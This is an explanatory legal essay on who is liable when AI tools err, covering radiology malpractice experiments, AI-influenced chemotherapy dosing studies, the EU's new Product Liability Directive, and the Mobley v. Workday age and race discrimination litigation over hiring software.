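Because there have been so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to decide invented ones. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 652 people a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed, and 682 people a case in which a radiologist missed lung cancer. They asked whether the radiologist was liable. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that AI had also missed the abnormality, or that AI had found it, and some of those who read about AI also learned its error rate.

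In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The figure was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 130 people, so the drop to 50% could easily be chance, but the increase of about 17 points is much harder to explain that way. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

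Participants were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rate. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half of participants supported the patient, but only one-third did if they were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans it clears that are abnormal. If a radiologist had instead dismissed a scan that the AI flagged, her lawyer would want the jury to know how many of the AI's flags are wrong. In the mammogram example, 92 out of 100 are wrong, which would make her decision look much less reckless.

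A second experiment, which Bernstein and colleagues published in *Nature Health* in 2026, reused the brain bleed case. In both versions, AI flagged the scan but the radiologist judged it normal. One radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's result, and the other read it both before and after. Of nearly 300 participants, about 75% blamed the radiologist who read once and 53% blamed the one who read twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. A news summary by AJMC (2026) reports this result backwards, but correctly adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

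Reading a scan twice takes time, and the experiment does not show that it catches more bleeds. It may only make the radiologist appear more careful. Double reading may still be useful, because a radiologist who has recorded her own view is less likely to adopt the software's without thinking. But a hospital that introduced it only to win lawsuits could use up hours that its radiologists need for other patients.

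### Following unusual advice

The experiments above concern advice that turned out to be right. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested Price, Gerke and Cohen's worry about non-standard treatment. They described a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy, and varied both the dose the AI recommended and the dose the doctor gave. About 2,000 American adults judged whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

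Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024, adding German adults and physicians. The table shows the average ratings from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most favourable to the doctor.

| AI's advice and the doctor's decision | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised the standard dose, doctor gave it | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| AI advised the standard dose, doctor gave another | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
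| AI advised another dose, doctor gave it | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| AI advised another dose, doctor gave the standard one | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

In the American figures, the AI's support added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and the standard dose added 0.29 points whether or not the AI supported it. A doctor who overrides the AI to give an unusual treatment therefore gets neither increase. A doctor who follows the AI's advice to give an unusual treatment gains 0.42 points and forgoes 0.29, which is reassuring for doctors who fear being punished for innovation.

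The German physicians' judgments matter most for German law, because courts there rely on medical experts. The physicians rated a doctor who followed unusual advice as highly as one who followed standard advice. Tacconelli and colleagues concluded that the physicians judged accepting and rejecting unusual advice equally, but this is less certain because the analysis included only 248 of them. The results are compatible with a gap of up to about 0.67 points in favour of accepting unusual advice, nearly as large as the gap found between accepting and rejecting standard advice.

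### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

Real malpractice cases differ from these experiments in ways that could change the result. Participants read a short account, while jurors hear days of testimony, watch opposing lawyers question the experts and then must agree on a verdict. A judge may end a case before it reaches a jury if the patient has no expert who will testify that the doctor fell below the standard of care. Many other claims settle. Participants in the chemotherapy experiment were also told that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is often the main dispute in a real case.

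The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of how often patients will win. The differences between groups are better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned the version they read. These differences suggest that a radiologist who overrode a correct flag will be in a weaker position when her insurer negotiates a settlement. A hospital can't use them alone to decide whether to buy the software, since the number of missed bleeds it prevents may far exceed the number of lawsuits it makes harder to defend.

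Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, called for laws to protect doctors when AI injures a patient despite being used as intended. The AMA wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Vaidya (2026) reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that a brief the AMA had released shortly before assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and health organisations.

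The AMA is right that a doctor cannot check everything, such as whether the software worked from incomplete laboratory results. But protecting doctors from liability would hurt patients unless they could sue someone else. If the law protected the doctor, *Riegel* protected the developer and the hospital had not been careless, the patient would have nobody to sue. It would be safer to make developers and hospitals clearly liable before reducing doctors' liability.

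### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union is about to make claims against developers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A recital treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). A hospital that builds its own software may also count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes organisations that develop a product for their own use.

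The directive does not require proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers factors such as the product's instructions, its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but two sets of rules make this easier.

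If a patient presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential. The court can also require the developer to present the material in an easily understood form, which would help a patient facing thousands of pages of test results.

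The other set consists of presumptions, which the developer can rebut. The court must presume that a product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose evidence as required;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the injury.

If a defect is established and the injury is typical of it, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. A broader presumption applies to complex technology when a patient still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or causation after disclosure. She then need only show that the defect or causal link is likely.

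Some of these rules do not fit a missed tumour well, because good software also misses tumours and a miss is rarely an obvious malfunction. The presumption about safety rules will be more useful once the AI Act's main duties for diagnostic devices begin in August 2028. Until then, a patient would mostly have to rely on breaches of medical device law. The broad presumption is probably the patient's best chance, but courts still have to decide how much difficulty is "excessive", and the developer will argue that a missed cancer is an accepted limitation that it disclosed to the hospital.

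Two less prominent provisions may matter just as much. Under the first, a developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient because someone else, such as the radiologist, contributed to her injury. Under the second, it cannot limit its liability to her by contract, so a licence like HeartWise's, which left the medical decisions to the clinic, would not be enough to avoid liability. The patient must still show that the software's defect was a cause of her injury, and a developer may argue that it was not if the radiologist ignored the output entirely.

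Developers still have several defences. They can argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. They can also argue that the defect arose after sale, unless it came from an update within their control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A patient normally has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known of the injury, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to sue expires after ten years, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

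The 1985 directive still governs products already on the market. It did not mention software, so patients whose hospitals use older programs may have to argue that the software is a product.

Rodgers would have had a better argument under the new directive, since a product no longer has to be tangible and a free one counts if the supplier provides it in the course of a commercial activity. A claim over a printed scoring table might still fail, because the directive's preamble keeps the principle that information is not a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. The CJEU held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could try to describe a wrong diagnosis as mere information, but accepting that argument would largely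 undo the directive's inclusion of software.

A wrongly detained defendant gains almost nothing from the directive, because it covers death, physical and medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not loss of liberty on its own.

### The directive that Europe withdrew

The Product Liability Directive does not help a patient prove that her hospital was careless in using software that had no defect. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof, according to a draft from the Council of the EU. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

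In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the AI Act itself gives the patient no compensation.

For now, a patient who sues a European hospital for negligence depends on national law. German courts generally presume that a gross treatment error caused the patient's injury if it could have caused an injury of that kind. A patient whose radiologist ignored an unmistakable tumour could benefit from this rule, whether or not the software had flagged the tumour. If the error was ordinary, the patient usually has to prove causation.

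## Is the developer of hiring software liable for rejected applicants?

The EU's new product liability rules will not help a rejected job applicant, because they do not compensate people for discrimination or purely financial loss alone. American discrimination law lets applicants sue over a rejection, but Congress wrote it mainly to regulate employers. An applicant whom a hundred companies rejected with the help of the same software could sue each company, but Derek Mobley instead sued the developer, Workday.

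### Derek Mobley's hundred rejections

Mobley is a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and got none of them. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he says he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50.

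His résumé gave his college and his graduation year, 1995, from which software could infer his race and age. Some employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. He says people with depression are likely to do worse on these tests.

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it contained too few facts to show that discrimination law covered Workday, but she let him file another, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The EEOC then filed a brief supporting him.

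### An agent but not an employment agency

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed most of Mobley's second complaint to proceed, but Judge Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. The statutes use that term for a business that finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday's software only when he applied.

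She accepted his other main argument, that Workday was the employers' agent. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination all define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, so an agent must obey the same prohibitions. Appeal courts elsewhere had applied this rule to outside companies that took over work employers traditionally do themselves. In a 1982 case, for example, a benefits administrator was liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher pension payments than women.

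Employers traditionally choose which applicants to reject. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated this task to Workday, whose website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". His rejection in the middle of the night also suggested that no human had read his application. Lin saw nothing in the statutes that made delegation to software different from delegation to a person.

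She was also worried about a gap in liability. At the hearing, she asked Workday's lawyer to imagine that a developer's software screened out everyone who had attended a historically black college, and that only the developer knew. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Nobody would then be liable unless the law covered the developer.

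The example is convincing, but it does not match Mobley's remaining claims. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to disadvantage anyone. The surviving claims are for disparate impact, and an employer can be liable for that without knowing how its software works. Employer liability still leaves a practical gap, because a judgment against one employer leaves the same software running at all the others, and the employer may be unable to find or fix the cause of the disparity.

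Lin decided only that the allegations, if true, could make Workday liable. The plaintiff's hundred rejections are weak evidence that the software disfavours older or black applicants, because every application also shared his work history. Lin thought the rejections and his allegations about biased training data were together enough to let him look for better evidence.

### How much control an employer needs

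Workday's best legal objection may be that its customers do not control the company. Under the common law of agency, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and subject to that person's control, and both must agree to this. An employer that buys Workday's software cannot see how the software weighs a résumé.

Lin herself relied on this lack of control. The Ninth Circuit, the appeal court above hers, held in *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993) that individual supervisors are not personally liable for discrimination, partly because an employer facing liability will stop its supervisors from discriminating. Lin replied that employers have less control over Workday than over their supervisors, so making Workday liable too would help prevent discrimination. Workday can argue that a company its customers control so little is not their agent.

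Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that an agency relationship requires a right to control the agent, but not constant use of that right. An employer can switch off a feature, override a result or end the contract. A lawyer is likewise a client's agent, even though the client cannot supervise her professional judgement. The EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, but Chang argues that the theory does not need the EEOC's support, because the word "agent" is in the statute and courts normally give an undefined legal term its common-law meaning.

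This is a good answer to the objection, though the Ninth Circuit has not yet considered it in Mobley's case. California's October 2025 regulations settle much of the question under state law by defining "agent" to include anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated system.

### A filter the employer wrote and a chatbot

If an employer tells Workday's software to reject everyone without a nursing licence, or everyone who graduated before 2000, the software carries out the instruction exactly. Lin compared this to an employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards those over 40. The employer is liable for the rule it chose, as iTutorGroup would have been for its alleged age limit, but the company that makes the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent.

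The distinction is harder to apply when the software learns a rule from the employer's past choices. If a company has mostly hired people in their twenties and the software begins to favour similar applicants, the preference came from the employer, but the developer built the software that reproduced it. Mobley alleges that one Workday feature works this way. Workday says the feature only connects employers to other companies' AI.

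General-purpose language models raise a different problem. Suppose a recruiter pastes 400 résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best 30. If the only test is whether the software performs an employer's traditional function, the chatbot's developer looks like the employer's agent, because its model has in effect rejected 370 people. But the developer never agreed to screen applicants for this employer and may not know that its model is being used to do so. The common law's requirement that both sides agree to the agency relationship should protect it.

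Chang reaches a similar result for a model whose developer publishes the weights and has no dealings with the employer. For chatbots, Chang relies on *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case that OpenAI won after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information. The journalist chose the prompt and recognised the falsehood within about an hour and a half, so he was still the one deciding. *Walters* is a weak comparison because a recruiter who invites the chatbot's top 30 without reading the other résumés leaves far more of the decision to the chatbot. The missing agreement is a better reason not to hold the chatbot's developer liable.

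That reason would no longer apply if the developer sold the same model as a recruitment service with a ranking feature. If a smaller company built the service on someone else's model, that company would more likely be the agent. In all these examples, the applicant can still sue the employer.

### A billion rejected applications

In February 2025 Mobley asked to bring his age claim as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. Four other applicants over 40 supported him with statements describing hundreds of applications and almost no interviews. Lin agreed in May, in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

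An applicant belongs to this group if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and did not recommend them, and the software either sent the result to the employer or rejected them automatically. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" label could count as not recommending the applicant. Lin left the parties to work out whether "good" would count too.

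Workday objected that the group might contain hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". The 1.1 billion figure counts applications rather than people, and it includes applications from people under 40 and applications to employers that never turned on the AI features, so it is not an estimate of discrimination.

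The threshold for this step is low. Mobley needed substantial allegations that the applicants were similarly situated, and the only immediate consequence was a court-approved notice inviting others to join. Workday can ask Lin to break up the collective once both sides have gathered evidence, and she will then examine the applicants' similarity more strictly. Members did not have to show they were qualified for the jobs, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could still affect who receives damages.

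In July 2025 Lin added applicants who had been scored or ranked by HiredScore, a product that Workday had bought in 2024. That December she approved a plan for notifying people. By April 2026, Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026) put the number of plaintiffs in the thousands.

### Whether the age law protects applicants

These applicants could all lose their federal age claims over a question unrelated to software, which is whether the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets applicants bring disparate impact claims. The Act bars employers from classifying "employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of job opportunities because of age. Courts agree that this wording supports disparate impact claims by employees, but they disagree about applicants.

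The Eleventh Circuit ruled against applicants in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016), and the Seventh Circuit did the same in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019). In *Kleber*, a 58-year-old lawyer had applied for a job whose advertisement asked for no more than seven years' experience. Both courts thought the disparate-impact provision of the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protected only people who already worked for the employer. The history of Title VII gives their reading some support, because Congress added applicants to its matching provision in 1972 but never added them to the age law.

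A trial court in Northern California had taken the opposite view in *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* in 2017. That case later settled for nearly $12 million, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, argued in support of Mobley that "any individual" must include a job applicant.

On 6 March 2026 Lin sided with the applicants, as HR Dive (2026) reported. Workday had argued that *Rabin* was no longer valid after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Lin replied that *Rabin* had not depended on deference, and that judges may still find an agency's view persuasive. She also gave little weight to Congress's failed attempts to amend the law.

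Workday asked to appeal immediately. Lin refused in July 2026 because an early appeal would not bring the case materially closer to its end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The parties may therefore spend years gathering evidence on a claim that the Ninth Circuit later rejects. For now, an applicant in Chicago who sued there would lose under *Kleber*, but she could have joined the collective in California. This dispute does not affect Mobley's race claim, because Title VII expressly mentions applicants.

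### California law and gaps in employment

The plaintiffs now have a fallback if they lose under the federal age law. On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed them to pursue race, sex and age discrimination claims under California's employment discrimination statute, even for people who live and apply for jobs outside the state. They had alleged that Workday designs, maintains and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court that makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct. The plaintiffs therefore do not first have to prove that each employer broke the law.

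At the hearing, Lin had called Workday's position "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. She suggested that if California's law did not govern software run from California, Workday might be subject to the laws of every place where someone applied.

The same ruling let Jill Hughes continue with a disability claim. She alleges that hiring software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or interruptions in employment, and reject people because of them. In March, Lin had dismissed an earlier version for lack of facts. The June decision on this claim was mainly procedural, as Lin rejected Workday's argument that Hughes had gone beyond the changes the court had permitted. Lin did not find that Workday's software penalises gaps, or that a gap is a reliable sign of disability. Many people with gaps were caring for children or looking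 for work, so Hughes will need evidence that the software disadvantages people with disabilities in particular.

Lin rejected two other additions because the plaintiffs had not asked permission for them. One was a claim about Asian American applicants, and the other was a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff.

### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

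Workday denies all the claims. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening* (2026), the company said its AI recruiting tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". It also says the technology assesses only job qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability, and that it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Customers can turn the AI features off or ignore them.

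Considering only qualifications is a good defense against a claim of intentional discrimination. It does not defeat a disparate impact claim, because a qualification such as familiarity with a new programming language can disadvantage older applicants. It may still help Workday justify that impact, because matching applicants' skills to those in the job advertisement is plausibly a reasonable factor other than age.

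The claim that Workday makes no hiring decisions depends on whether recruiters ever open an application marked "low". Chang would call the developer an agent whenever recruiters almost always follow its recommendations, even if they are free to disagree. Under that test, though, Workday could be an agent for some customers and not others, which would make it harder to try thousands of applicants' claims together.

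Lin's preliminary answer was that the common practice is the AI recommendation system itself, however much weight each employer gives it. Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, complains in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that she used the phrase "AI recommendation system" for most of her opinion without defining it. The complaint has some force because Candidate Skills Match and HiredScore may work differently, and Workday's more than ten thousand customers choose which features to use and write their own job advertisements.

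Combining so many employers can also create a disparity that none of them has. Suppose the software recommends applicants of every age at the same rate within each of two companies:

| | Under 40: applicants | Under 40: recommended | 40 and over: applicants | 40 and over: recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Company B | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
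| Both together | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

The whole gap in the combined figures arises because older people applied more often to the company that recommends fewer applicants, although it looks like severe discrimination. The plaintiffs' expert will have to compare people who applied for the same or similar jobs before combining the results. If older applicants do worse in most of those comparisons, the software becomes a much more likely cause than any one employer's preferences.

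That analysis needs data the plaintiffs have had trouble getting. In 2025, Lin thought Workday could probably retrieve applicants' records because its contracts let it do so under a court order. But on 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. She held that the contract clause did not give Workday a legal right to demand the data, so it did not control the data. According to Maatman and colleagues, some customers that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the parties to sort this out between themselves.

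Beeler also ruled that lawyer–client privilege protects the data from Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet. The ruling lets a developer advertise that it tests for bias while withholding the results from people who say it harmed them. If Workday wants to use favourable results as evidence at trial, it will probably have to disclose much more about them. The plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools itself.

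No court has yet decided whether Workday's software disadvantages anyone. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment within the next few years. At that stage, a judge considers whether the evidence justifies a trial.

### Suing the employer as well or instead

In August 2025 Arshon Harper took the more traditional route of suing the employer, the broadcaster Sirius XM, and not the software's developer, iCIMS. He alleged in a federal court in Michigan that Sirius XM had used the software to help reject him for about 150 jobs, and that the software disadvantaged black applicants through proxies such as postcodes and education. No court appears to have ruled on whether the software discriminated.

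*Harper v. Sirius XM* does not raise the hardest questions in Mobley's case. Sirius XM is plainly an employer, Title VII covers applicants, and one company's records should show how it configured the software and how other applicants fared. But even if Harper won on every claim, the ruling would directly change hiring only at Sirius XM.

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed a complaint against both an employer, Intuit, and the developer of its video interview platform, HireVue. They filed it with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who worked at Intuit and had to take a HireVue interview when she applied for a promotion. The complaint alleges that Intuit refused her request for human-generated captions, and that the feedback after her rejection advised her to practise "active listening". It also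 argues that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and for people who speak some dialects of English.

Both companies deny wrongdoing, and HireVue has said that Intuit did not use its AI assessment in this interview. If that is right, the part of the complaint about automated scoring fails. The claim that Intuit should have provided captions could still succeed, because it does not depend on the scoring. Neither agency appears to have announced a finding. Federal law requires the EEOC to keep such complaints confidential, so the public may not learn the outcome unless D.K. goes to court.

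### Who finally pays

Employers and developers often agree in advance who will bear the cost of a lawsuit. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to reimburse the other for certain losses. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates such clauses with its customers, and argues that they spread the risk better than exempting developers from liability would.

Suppose a court orders an employer to pay a rejected applicant $100,000, and the employer's contract with the developer makes the developer responsible for 80% of such losses. The applicant collects $100,000 from the employer, which then recovers $80,000 from the developer. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the employer loses the $80,000 and the applicant's award is unaffected. She never signed the contract, so it cannot limit what she is owed. The companies also cannot settle whether the developer is the employer's agent by calling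 it an independent contractor in the contract, because courts look at the actual relationship.

An employer whose contract doesn't require the developer to reimburse it may have to pay the full cost of a discrimination judgment. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Title VII gave an airline no right to make its unions share the cost of such a judgment, even if they were partly responsible. A small employer has little power to negotiate with a large developer and may have to accept a clause that limits reimbursement to a year's subscription fees. The developer would then have less reason to fix a biased product, unless applicants could also sue it directly.
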